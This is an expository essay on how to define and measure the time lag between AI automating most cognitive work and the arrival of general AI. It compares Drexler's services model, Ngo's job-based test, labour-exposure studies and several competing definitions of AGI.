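# How to measure the time lag between AI automating most cognitive work and the arrival of general AI

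## The claim and what has to be chosen to measure it

AI may come to do most cognitive work before any single system has general intelligence. Separate programs for tasks such as translation, bookkeeping and legal drafting could together cover most office and professional work while the best single system still fell short of people at many tasks. The lag is the time from when AI can do most cognitive work to when general AI exists. General AI here means a single system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. If general AI comes first, the lag is negative.

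The lag became a question of its own after K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote it between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to researchers who study how advanced AI could go wrong. Many of them pictured advanced AI as a single powerful agent that rewrites its own software, becomes far more intelligent than people and acts on the world to achieve its own goals. Drexler thought this picture no longer matched what developers were building, and he proposed another, which he called comprehensive AI services.

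### Services that make services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service typically delivers a bounded result, with bounded resources, in a bounded time. In his favourite example, translation, the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. A service can perform a narrow task while drawing on very broad knowledge. A translation system, for instance, might draw on deeper knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any human translator has. Drexler sees no reason why this would lead it to start making plans for the world, since developers who optimise it for quality and low cost push it to spend all its computation on translating.

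He also distinguishes learning from competence. People learn and perform with the same brain, but a developer can train a system and then release it as fixed software that does its job without learning anything more.

Drexler argues that such services can add up to general intelligence if they include AI development. He assumes that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks, bit by bit. Developing AI consists of such tasks, from working out what the client wants and suggesting a design to building the system, testing it, watching it in use and upgrading it. If so, AI can take over each of these tasks as a service. A collection that includes these services can then develop a new service when it gets a request that its existing ones can't meet.

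Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and the existing services as tiles that cover parts of it, with broader services as larger tiles. A gap is a kind of work that no service yet does. When a request falls in a gap, a system that specialises in training other systems may fill it using fresh data. If that fails, automated research can search through designs, training methods and data sets until something works, though this takes more time and resources. The collection of services can therefore extend to any task, although no single service is general. Drexler treats "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" as equivalent to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

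The argument establishes that if AI can automate every task piece by piece, nobody needs to build a general agent to get general capabilities. It starts by assuming that AI can do this and gives no independent reason to think so. If some kinds of work cannot be automated this way, the gaps stay open.

A general agent would hold the same functions inside one system, and Drexler argues that this makes it harder to build. An agent that improves itself has to do the equivalent of all AI research, and putting that research inside a single machine hides its complexity but doesn't remove any of it. He also sees weak demand for such a machine, because people pay to have a car driven, a spacecraft designed or a theorem proved, and services can do all of these. Engineers who work with services can test the parts separately, set rival systems to check each other, and keep the system that does the building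 apart from the system it builds. Drexler takes much the same view in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity."

Still, the two pictures overlap. The collection may include agents with limited jobs. A complete collection would also include a service that coordinates the others, so that a user could ask for anything through a single interface. Somebody could also use the collection to build the kind of self-modifying agent that worries safety researchers. Drexler concedes that no clear boundary separates safe services from unsafe agents, and he says that development toward comprehensive services could branch off into general agents.

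From this he infers an order in which very high-level services come first and general agents follow. In one place he forecasts, by suggesting that these services "would precede" such agents, but in another he raises only the possibility that they "can precede" them. He does not say in either place how long the gap would be.

### "Significantly before"

Richard Ngo's blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (12 January 2019) put the point about order in a more testable form. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had talked with Drexler several times over the preceding months, was "broadly sympathetic" to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs "significantly before" anyone develops a single superhuman system. He meant a unified system that matches or beats any human at nearly all cognitive tasks.

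He also proposed a mechanism. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, might keep succeeding wherever training data is plentiful but never learn to reason in general ways. A system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as people do. If the same happened in most professions, society would change enormously while general AI was still some way off.

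Ngo was not persuaded by the rest of the model. He argued that many complex tasks do not split neatly into parts. To write the post, for example, he had to keep a whole impression of Drexler's ideas in his head, and he could not see how several services would share that work. He expected unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services. Since a person can accept Drexler's order of events but reject most of his reasons for it, the lag is worth measuring separately from the rest of the debate.

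Ngo also worried that Drexler had replaced one fuzzy concept, general AI, with another, the service. Ngo's own sentence has the same problem, because both events are loosely defined and so is the word "significantly". In a question thread about the sentence on LessWrong, a public online forum where AI safety researchers debate, someone asked how many years "significantly before" means. Ngo replied with a detailed test based on a list of professions.

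A long lag could give people time to use advanced services to prepare for general agents, although critics dispute that such a period would exist. Measuring the lag would also test Drexler's model, which expects the services to come first. A general system that arrived before them, or at the same time, would count against that order.

### The four choices

Ngo's claim is true or false only once someone specifies the event that starts the lag, the event that ends it, the unit, and the statistic that turns two uncertain dates into one number.

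A family renovating a house has the same problem when a friend asks how long the house was nearly finished before it was finished. Suppose the house was habitable after month six, the family moved in after month eight, the painters left after month nine and the inspector signed off after month twelve. The answer is anywhere from one to six months, depending on which two events they pick. They could also give the gap as a share of the work. The three months from habitable to painted, for example, are a third of the nine months of work up to then. A builder predicting the gap for the next house might use the median of past jobs or the average, and one disastrous job can double the average without changing the median.

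Dating the start event requires a list of cognitive work and a way to count "most" of it, by jobs, tasks, hours or wages. It also requires a standard of quality for "can replace", and perhaps a price. Work is automatable when AI could do it to a stated standard, whether or not anyone uses AI for it, and automated when AI does it in practice. People often use the two words interchangeably, but law, habit and cost can delay use for years after work becomes automatable. Ngo's wording, "can replace", suggests the date when work becomes automatable.

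In Drexler's model, the date of the start event also depends on whether a job counts as covered when the collection of services could produce a service to do it, or only when that service exists. For example, there might be no service that does a tax inspector's work, even though the collection could produce one within a week of a request. Counting such jobs as covered puts the start event earlier, perhaps close to when AI research becomes automatable, than waiting for a working service in each profession.

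**The end event.** Ngo set a high bar by requiring a single system to equal any human at nearly every cognitive task. A system that equalled ordinary professionals would arrive sooner. The lag also depends on what counts as a single system. Drexler's complete collection, with its seamless interface, would look like one system to its user. If it counts as general AI, the lag is only the time AI needs to go from doing most cognitive work to doing nearly all of it. If only a self-modifying agent counts, the lag might last as long as people choose not to build one, though Drexler thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

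This choice has become harder since 2019. Companies now train one large model on very general data and adapt it to many tasks, so a single model may power thousands of services. The lag could then be the time between two stages in the progress of one kind of system, whereas Drexler and Ngo had in mind two kinds.

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the measured lag depends on these two choices. Suppose AI becomes able to do most cognitive work in 2030 and actually does most of it by 2036. Suppose also that a single system matches ordinary professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks in 2034 and matches the best people in 2040.

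| | End: one system equals ordinary professionals (2034) | End: one system equals the best people (2040) |
|---|---|---|
| **Start: AI could do most cognitive work (2030)** | 4 years | 10 years |
| **Start: AI does most cognitive work in practice (2036)** | −2 years | 4 years |

Two forecasters could agree on every date in this history and still disagree about the claim, because they could choose different events to mark the automation of most cognitive work and the arrival of general AI. The claim looks plainly true if the chosen events give a lag of ten years, but it is false if they give a lag of minus two.

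**The unit.** Years are probably the right unit for anyone who has to pass a law or retrain a workforce. But a two-year lag is half of a four-year wait for general AI and only a tenth of a twenty-year wait, so a forecaster can also express the lag as a fraction of the time from some reference date to the arrival of general AI. The lag could also be measured in computing power, research effort or economic growth. The choice matters for Drexler's model because he expects AI services to speed up AI research. If they do, AI will progress more in a year after the start event than in a year before it, and the lag could be short in years but include a lot of research.

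A forecast of the lag has to combine two uncertain dates, and the result depends on the statistic chosen. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to three futures: the start and end events come in 2028 and 2040, in 2032 and 2033, or in 2036 and 2037. The median start date is 2032 and the median end date is 2037, so subtracting the medians gives a lag of five years. But the lags in the three futures are 12, 1 and 1 years, so the median lag is one year and the mean lag is about 4.7 years.

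If "significantly" means at least three years, this forecaster supports Ngo's claim when she subtracts the medians or uses the mean lag, but rejects it when she uses the median lag. Instead of a single estimate of the lag, she could report a one-third probability that it will exceed three years.

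## When most cognitive work counts as automated

Ngo's reply in the LessWrong thread gave the start of the lag a definition that people could check. He listed ten cognitively difficult jobs: lawyer, doctor, speechwriter, chief executive, engineer, scientist, accountant, trader, consultant and venture capitalist. A job on the list becomes automatable once a publicly accessible AI service meets either of two conditions:

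- **Speed:** an equally skilled person who uses the service does the job just as well in under a quarter of the time a specialist once needed.
- **Training:** someone with little skill or training who uses the service does the job in about the time a specialist once needed.

Ngo claimed that more than 75% of the jobs would pass within the first 75% of the wait for general AI, though he admitted that his percentages were arbitrary. With ten jobs, "more than 75%" means at least eight.

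### What each clause lets in and leaves out

The list contains only prestigious jobs and leaves out bookkeeping, customer support, translation and data entry, which are cognitive work that AI may well take over sooner. Each job counts equally, so venture capital, a tiny occupation, matters as much as accountancy. Ngo also ended the list with "etc.", so it has no fixed length, and the length affects the result. If eight of the ten jobs pass and someone adds four that don't, the share falls from 80% to 57%.

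A few of the ten are hard to score. Nobody knows how long it takes to do a chief executive's job once. For traders, "just as well" could mean as well as traders used to do or as well as their rivals do now. If every trader gets the same service, each may analyse four times as many companies without making more money.

The words "publicly accessible" exclude a system that a bank or an AI company keeps for its own use. They also require the service to exist already, whereas Drexler's model didn't specify whether it had to. But Ngo set no limit on price, so a service that costs more than the specialist would still qualify.

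The speed condition concerns how much work gets done per hour, so it can be met without anyone losing their job. If the work of 100 accountants now takes a quarter of the time, their firm could dismiss 75 of them, take on four times as many clients, or cut everyone's hours by three quarters. Ngo's original claim was that services can replace people, but meeting this condition shows only that fewer people are needed for the old workload.

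It is still a demanding condition, because the parts of a job that AI doesn't touch soon dominate. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the working hours by a factor *s*, the time left is

1 − *f* + *f*/*s*

of the original. With a tenfold speed-up, *f* has to exceed 83% before the total drops below a quarter. Even if AI does its part instantly, that part has to be more than 75% of the job. A service that makes every part of the job exactly four times faster just misses.

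The training condition instead covers jobs that no longer need an expert. Each job may still need one person, probably on lower pay. Ngo omits "just as well" here, though he presumably meant it to apply, since otherwise a novice who did the job badly in the usual time would meet the condition. An AI that needs no human help easily meets it, because an untrained person can forward the request to the AI.

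Some large changes meet neither criterion. Suppose AI does the work that now fills 70% of every lawyer's hours, but the remaining 30% still requires a lawyer. A firm could handle its old workload with 30 lawyers instead of 100, but the job would not be automatable on Ngo's test. The cut-off also means that a small change in speed can change the count sharply. If the time needed for all ten jobs fell from 26% to 24% of the old time, the number passing on speed would rise from zero to ten.

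### Whole jobs or separate tasks

Two estimates of how many American jobs machines could take over show how much the result depends on the unit counted. Both were published before language models could do much office work, so their figures are out of date.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimates the probability of automation for each of 702 whole occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand, calling an occupation automatable only if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. To estimate the probabilities, they fitted a statistical model to these labels, using nine ratings of qualities they expected to be hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and social perceptiveness. Occupations with a probability above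 70% employed 47% of American workers.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from the same probabilities but looked at individual workers. They used a survey in which people reported what they did at work, estimated how those tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and then predicted a probability for each person's job. At the same 70% cut-off, only 9% of American workers were at high risk. Of the 138 million jobs in Frey and Osborne's data, that would be about 12 million, compared with the roughly 65 million that Frey and Osborne put at high risk.

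The gap arises because Frey and Osborne applied their rule, that every task must be automatable, to a general description of each occupation. Such descriptions play down a good deal of what workers do. Frey and Osborne's model gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of automation, but according to Arntz and colleagues, only 24% of these clerks do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the model's figure was 92%, and only 4% work without either.

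Some of the drop from 47% to 9% may come from the statistical method. A regression pulls individual predictions toward the average, and the predictions for individual workers do lie closer to the middle, so fewer exceed 70%. Still, the two estimates differ by a factor of five despite relying on the same guesses about technology. The same problem applies to "lawyer" on Ngo's list, since some lawyers draft wills all day and others spend weeks in court.

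### Half the time, or no edits

Most recent measures therefore count tasks. The best known comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. They called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes a person by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. They described the 50% threshold as "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters could interpret it easily.

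Ngo's speed condition is much harder to meet, because saving half the time doubles a worker's output, while saving 75% quadruples it. If AI saved exactly half the time on every task in a job, the job would be 100% exposed but would still take twice as long as Ngo allows. Exposure also has no counterpart to his training condition, and Eloundou and colleagues say it does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

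Their results depend heavily on whether they count software that nobody has built yet. Their human raters estimated that only 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model on its own, but up to 49% did with additional software and other generative models. They usually compromise by giving half credit to tasks that need these additions.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested what happens when that credit changes. Using the 2023 ratings, they counted the American workers in occupations with an exposure score above one half. The count was 5.5 million with no credit for added software or vision, and 74.1 million with full credit. They regard the choice of credit as a value judgement that no data can settle, but a forecaster measuring the lag can base it on the claim being tested. Drexler's services are largely added software,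 so giving full credit amounts to counting a job as covered once somebody could build the service. Under Ngo's test, a service gets no credit until it is available.

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that the 2023 scores are still widely used, although the models behind them are now far out of date. Repeating the procedure with newer models doesn't solve the problem. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and colleagues, who gave the 2023 rating instructions to three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The score apparently depends on which model does the rating as well as on what AI can do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares five other measures and finds that they also disagree about which occupations are most exposed.

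Mouchel and colleagues offer one of several replacements. They keep the 50% threshold but use seven openly available models and give them recent news and research about AI. Each model splits a task into parts and rates it by the part that takes most of the time, so a task no longer counts as exposed merely because AI can speed up a minor part. In their main calibrated version, the score for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86. They designed the index to be updated as AI improves, which is important for dating the start of the lag.

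Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measure the quality of AI output rather than the time it saves. They gave examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks to a pool of 41 language models and asked people with experience of the work to rate the results. The main test was whether a manager would accept the output without edits. Across all models, 60% of the outputs were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. If "most" means more than half, the share of outputs is high enough at the lowest standard, just short at the middle one and far short at the highest.

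This comes closer to measuring replacement than exposure does, but the researchers had already removed tasks on which a language model seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of the time, so the percentages apply to work that favours the model. The labour saved may also be less than a high success rate suggests. If half of the drafts are usable but nobody knows which half, someone still has to read them all.

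All task measures have a weakness in common, because tasks may not add up to a job. Lund and colleagues discuss a model by Demirer and colleagues in which AI does unbroken chains of steps and firms regroup the rest into new jobs. For a job with five equal steps, a task count gives 60% whether AI can do the first three steps or the first, third and fifth. But a person takes over only once in the first case, while in the second the work changes hands four times, and a firm may decide that automating it isn't worth the trouble.

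### Able to do the work, and able to replace everyone

The share of tasks AI can do also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose AI can do all the work in eight of ten occupations, but the other two earn 60% of the wages. AI can then do 80% of the work if occupations count equally, but 40% if they are weighted by wages. In practice, weighting by wages would probably make the lag start earlier, because work exposed to AI tends to pay well. In the version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that uses no data on actual AI use, average exposure is 0.49 for the best-paid fifth of American workers and 0.13 for the worst-paid fifth.

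In a 2023 report on the speed of AI progress for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. He also defined cognitive tasks more broadly than Ngo did, including any part of a workflow that somebody could do remotely or that the human brain does. For example, a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, but the physical repair does not.

Davidson's main milestones refer to tasks that AI could "readily" perform or automate. AI can readily perform a task if two things are true:

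1. It would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI can do the task in practice.
2. They could finish these changes within a year if they made them one of their priorities.

The organisations don't have to do any of this, so "readily" still describes what could be automated. But it rules out some cases that Ngo's test admits. If a hospital could buy an excellent diagnostic system today but would need three years to rebuild its records around it, the system might satisfy Ngo's test but would fail Davidson's. A profitable system that a bank keeps to itself would satisfy Davidson's test but not Ngo's. Neither test deals clearly with legal bans, although a ban could make adoption unprofitable.

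Davidson separates performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task if it is capable enough and people can run one copy. To automate the task, it also has to run in enough copies to replace every person who does it. Suppose there are a million lawyers but only enough chips to run AI copies that match the output of 100,000 of them. AI could then perform legal work but automate only a tenth of it. In Davidson's model the distinction mostly shifts dates by less than a year, since the computing power needed to run trained systems rarely limits automation. It would matter more if the most capable systems turned out to be very expensive to run.

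Even when enough copies could run, people may not use them, and workers often respond to new machines by switching to other tasks, as Arntz and colleagues point out. Dating actual automation therefore requires a record of use.

Anthropic has built a measure of automation from how people use its Claude models. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task registers only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use. It then gets a weight between one half and one, which is higher if people hand the task over to Claude than if they work on it together. Only 7.6% of the tasks the researchers could match have a score above zero. A zero might mean that AI can't do the task, that firms are slow to adopt AI, or that people use another company's product. A task must also have scored at least one half in the 2023 exposure ratings, however often people bring it to Claude, so the measure still depends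 partly on an old judgement about what AI could do.

Better records are possible within an organisation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, worry that test scores may not reflect how far AI companies have automated their own research. They propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how its spending divides between labour and capital, and what AI systems have permission to do. They think no single measure would be enough, because each can change for reasons other than automation. An expanding company, for example, might hire more researchers even while AI does a growing share of the work.

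### What happens if the people leave

All of these measures start from the work and ask how much of it AI can do or speed up. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, took another approach in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She imagines a sector of the economy from which all the people suddenly disappear, and asks how much of its output disappears with them. This gives three milestones:

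- **Adequacy:** the loss first falls below 100%, so the machines can produce something on their own, however little.
- **Parity:** losing the AIs would slow the sector down more than losing all the people would.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Without people, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would drop to nothing. Without the machines, yields would fall by well over 90%, according to Cotra. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farming depends on both people and machines. So a 90% loss without machines does not mean that machines do 90% of the farming and could produce 90% of the food without people.

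AI has reached supremacy in chess. A computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner, who can only defer to it or make its moves worse.

Parity implies adequacy, because if the loss from removing the AIs is larger and can't exceed 100%, the loss from removing the people must be below 100%. But parity doesn't guarantee that AI can do most of the work alone. If a sector would lose 90% of its output without AI and 80% without people, it has passed parity, yet the AIs alone would produce only a fifth of its current output. To match the word "most", a forecaster could start the lag when removing the people would reduce output by less than half. Cotra doesn't name that point, but her measure allows for it. She once defined the full automation of AI research as a slowdown of less than 25% at the leading company, a threshold she places somewhat beyond parity.

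Cotra's milestones measure whether AI can do the work without people, which time savings don't show. A sector can meet Ngo's speed condition without reaching adequacy, because workers can become four times as fast and still be indispensable. A sector might also reach adequacy without meeting the speed condition. For example, many AI agents might produce a small amount of poor legal work without supervision, which would count as adequacy, while saving skilled lawyers very little time.

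The drawback is that nobody runs the experiment. Cotra notes that AI might become adequate at AI research without anyone noticing, since no company would hand over its research as soon as AI could barely manage it. A forecaster has to use smaller trials to estimate the loss, such as projects that AI agents carry out from start to finish without help.

### One lawyer's week

A made-up example, which uses hours as a proxy for both tasks and pay, shows how much these tests differ. A lawyer works 40 hours a week, spending 30 on research, drafting and document review, and 10 with clients or in court. A new AI service does the desk work, but she must check all of it before it leaves the office, which takes six hours. Her old workload now takes her 16 hours a week.

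| Test | Result for the lawyer's job |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: can machines do every task? | No. Checking, client work and court work remain. |
| Eloundou and colleagues: where does AI save at least half the time? | 30 of 40 hours, so the job is 75% exposed, or 37.5% if the service gets half credit as added software. |
| Ngo, speed: does the work take under 10 hours? | No. It takes 16. |
| Ngo, training: could a novice do it in about 40 hours? | No. A novice can't check the drafts or argue in court. |
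| Davidson: how much could AI readily perform? | 24 of 40 hours, or 60%, if adoption is profitable and takes at most a year. |
| Actual use, if a quarter of lawyers have the service | 15% of lawyers' old hours. |
| Cotra: what would disappear with the lawyers? | Everything, so the sector is below adequacy. |

AI does most of this job by two standards in the table, exposure with full credit and Davidson's share of tasks, but not by the others. Removing the AI would cut output by 60%, which is less than removing the lawyer would, because she now does two and a half times her old workload and would go back to the old amount without it.

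Even if the desk work needed no checking, the job would narrowly fail Ngo's speed condition, because the 10 hours with clients and in court are exactly a quarter of the week. If a better service cut the checking to two hours and the client and court work to seven, the total would be nine hours and the job would pass. Every lawyer would still have a full week if clients wanted about 4.4 times as much legal work as before. And because nothing leaves the office without a lawyer's approval, the sector would remain below adequacy, the lowest of Cotra's milestones, even though the same work would count as automatable for Ngo.

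Real data on legal work show a similar split. In the calibrated index by Mouchel and colleagues, legal occupations have an average exposure of 0.60, compared with about 0.25 for all occupations. Yet legal work had the lowest success rate of the job families that Mertens and colleagues studied, with 49.8% of outputs usable without edits. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the findings needn't conflict, because a draft contract can save a lawyer hours of work even if a bad clause has to be fixed before it is sent.

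### Whether to freeze the list of work

The tasks people do for a living keep changing. Lund and colleagues note that O\*NET's twelve quarterly updates since 2023 have added, dropped and re-rated tasks. AI causes some of these changes. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI takes on more research, human researchers may shift toward checking that it designed and ran the experiments correctly. The lawyer's six hours of checking are also work that nobody had to do before the service existed.

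A forecaster can freeze the list of tasks at a base year or let it grow. Suppose the list has 100 equally important tasks in 2019, and by 2032 AI can do 80 of them but people have taken up 100 new tasks that it can't do. AI can then do 80% of the work on the frozen list and 40% on the full list. If the list also drops the 80 tasks because people no longer do them, the 120 that remain are all tasks AI can't do, and the share is zero. Dropping tasks this way is a real risk with O\*NET, which relies partly on surveys of workers, who can report only what they still do.

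A related problem is that a task's share of the economy usually shrinks when AI makes the task cheap. If the price of a legal research memo falls from $1,000 to $10 and firms order five times as many, spending on memos drops by 95%. Weighting tasks by current spending would then make legal research count for little just when AI had taken it over. Davidson's fixed 2020 values avoid this, though he lists new tasks as a weakness of his approach.

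Freezing the list also has a drawback, because an old list gradually comes to describe work that few people do. A list from the year 1000 would be mostly farming, and modern machinery would very likely meet Ngo's speed condition for most of it. Most of the work of that time has been automatable in his sense for decades, without general AI or an end to human employment.

Freezing the list at 2019 makes the most sense for Ngo's claim, because he was talking about jobs that existed then and a forecast's target shouldn't change after the forecast is made. Someone who cares about whether people will still have work should also use the current list and report both results.

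A growing list would also distort the lag. To keep covering most of the list, AI would have to master new kinds of work about as fast as people invent them. Systems that could do this would already have much of what people mean by general intelligence, whether or not they formed a single system. The start event would move closer to the arrival of general AI, and the lag would look short even if AI had been able to do nearly all the work of 2019 for many years.

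## What counts as general AI

Forecasters use "general AI" for several different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes eight definitions, ranging from doing most valuable work to carrying out AI research without people.

The definition of general AI can determine whether the lag is positive, zero or negative before anyone looks at evidence. If general AI must be able to do most cognitive work, it can't arrive before the start event. If that is the only requirement, the lag is zero. If the definition covers mental abilities but not jobs, general AI may well come first.

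### Defining general AI by the work it can do

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks how prominent forecasters changed their dates for general AI between 2023 and 2026. It defines general AI as AI that could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. This is almost the same as the start event, so if most cognitive work becomes automatable in 2031, general AI arrives in 2031 too. Ngo's claim that services come "significantly before" general AI is then false by definition.

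A gap can still appear if we define the two events by different standards. Suppose that, for most jobs, AI meets Ngo's speed condition in 2029 and FutureSearch's stricter standard in 2031. The lag is then two years, but it measures how long AI takes to go from helping people to outdoing them. The lag would be the same whether one system did all the work or ten thousand separate programs did.

FutureSearch also uses three phrases that could refer to different dates: the title refers to automating "all" cognitive labour, the definition to "most" of it being automatable, and the chart's caption to most of it being fully automated. FutureSearch concedes that the shared definition is a stretch for some of the forecasters on the chart, so readers shouldn't treat their dates as forecasts of the same event.

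OpenAI defines general AI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This differs from the start event because it includes physical work. How much difference that makes depends on how much of the economy's work is cognitive. Let *c* be the cognitive share of all economically valuable work, and suppose AI outperforms people at a fraction *a* of cognitive work and at no physical work. AI then meets the condition on work when

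*a* × *c* > 1/2

If cognitive work makes up 80% of all work, AI has to outperform people at more than 62.5% of cognitive work to qualify as general. If the share is 60%, AI has to outperform them at more than about 83%. If it is 50% or less, AI can't qualify without robots. Since the start event requires only about half of cognitive work, the lag could be the short time AI needs to get from 50% to 62.5%, or it could last until robots can do a lot of physical work. In either case, the lag has little to do with whether any system is general.

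Because the charter uses the plural "systems", a collection of specialised services would also qualify. OpenAI does write there that it expects AI to have broad effects on society before general AI arrives. This is a weaker claim than Ngo's, because AI could affect society broadly long before it could do most cognitive work.

Definitions that begin with ability can end up in the same place once someone makes them testable. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It is hard to check whether a machine has a laureate's intellect. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* therefore translates the prediction into work that such AI could automate:

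- all or nearly all of AI research and development;
- nearly all the remote work in scientific research at any given company, in most relevant fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Defining general AI as AI that could take over the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs makes the prediction much easier to check. It also means that the end event includes most of the start event, because such AI could already do most cognitive work. The lag therefore can't be negative, and it lasts only as long as AI takes to get from "most" to "the vast majority".

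### Defining general AI by its abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tests for this in ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10% of the score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as general AI.

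On the scale developed by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The total can therefore mislead, since a system with full marks in the nine other domains and zero in memory storage would score 90%, yet Hendrycks and colleagues say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. A forecaster who uses the scale should wait for a score of 100% before counting a system as general AI, or at least set a minimum for every domain.

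Under this definition, the lag could be positive or negative. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish general AI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people, and they allow that related kinds of AI may come before or after general AI. Services without lasting memory might draft contracts, keep accounts and translate documents well enough to cover most cognitive work before any system scored 100%, which would make the lag positive. But a well-educated adult needs years of training to practise medicine or audit a bank, so a system could match that adult in all ten domains and still lack the specialist knowledge for most of the jobs on Ngo's list. The lag would then be negative, though it might be short, because a system with a full score would also be good at learning.

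The scale leaves some room for dispute about when general AI arrives, because it has no fixed set of questions and people can grade a system themselves and reach different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't settle whether a system passes if it performs well only when prompted.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for Google DeepMind's levels of general AI. A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one above everybody. The word "most" is again a problem, because a competent general AI can do most tasks about as well as a typical skilled worker, which is close to the start event. The lag is then near zero unless the forecaster requires a single system to do all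 those tasks.

The levels also treat breadth as either "narrow" or "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have criticised this and prefer five degrees of breadth. Their objection matters for dating the end event, because a system that goes from 60% to 95% of tasks over several years has no obvious day on which it stops being narrow.

The comparison group can matter as much as the percentile. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* argues that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, instead proposes comparing systems with a broad sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. It would test ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and the ability to monitor one's own thinking,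 and show where a system falls in the human range on each. It describes a system above the median on all ten as likely to do well in many real situations, but doesn't declare it general AI. Being better than half of such adults at reasoning and attention is very different from being better than half of tax lawyers at tax law, so two definitions of general AI that both use the 50th percentile could be met years apart.

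According to The Decoder, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If most cognitive work becomes automatable one year after minimal AGI, the lag is minus one year when measured to minimal AGI and two to five years when measured to full AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute, which Legg helps to direct, requires general AI to show all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

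Legg's proposed test has two parts. A system must pass a large set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people must fail to find a weakness after months of searching. If the search takes six months, nobody knows that the end event has happened until six months later. The forecaster should record the date of the version that passed, or the lag will include testing time.

Top-expert-dominating AI is a stricter standard still. It must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which Sarma and colleagues say include adapting to new situations and learning new skills. A system that equals the best lawyers, doctors and accountants can do most cognitive work, so it seems the lag can't be negative.

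The lag can be negative if the two events have different rules about access. Ngo's test counts only services that the public can use. Suppose a company builds a top-expert-dominating AI in 2032 but releases it in 2033, and most jobs become automatable for the public only then. If the AI counts from when it was built, the lag is minus one year, purely because of the release date. Such a gap is plausible, since OpenAI had an internal model in September 2026 that was more capable than the GPT-6 Astra it had just released, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Either both events should count internal systems or neither should, and any limit on price should also apply to both or neither.

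Ngo later proposed calling a system general for a time *t* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The end event then has a separate date for each *t*. Suppose AI reaches this standard for one-hour tasks in 2027, one-day tasks in 2029, one-month tasks in 2032 and one-year tasks in 2036. If the start event comes in 2030, the lags are −3, −1, 2 and 6 years.

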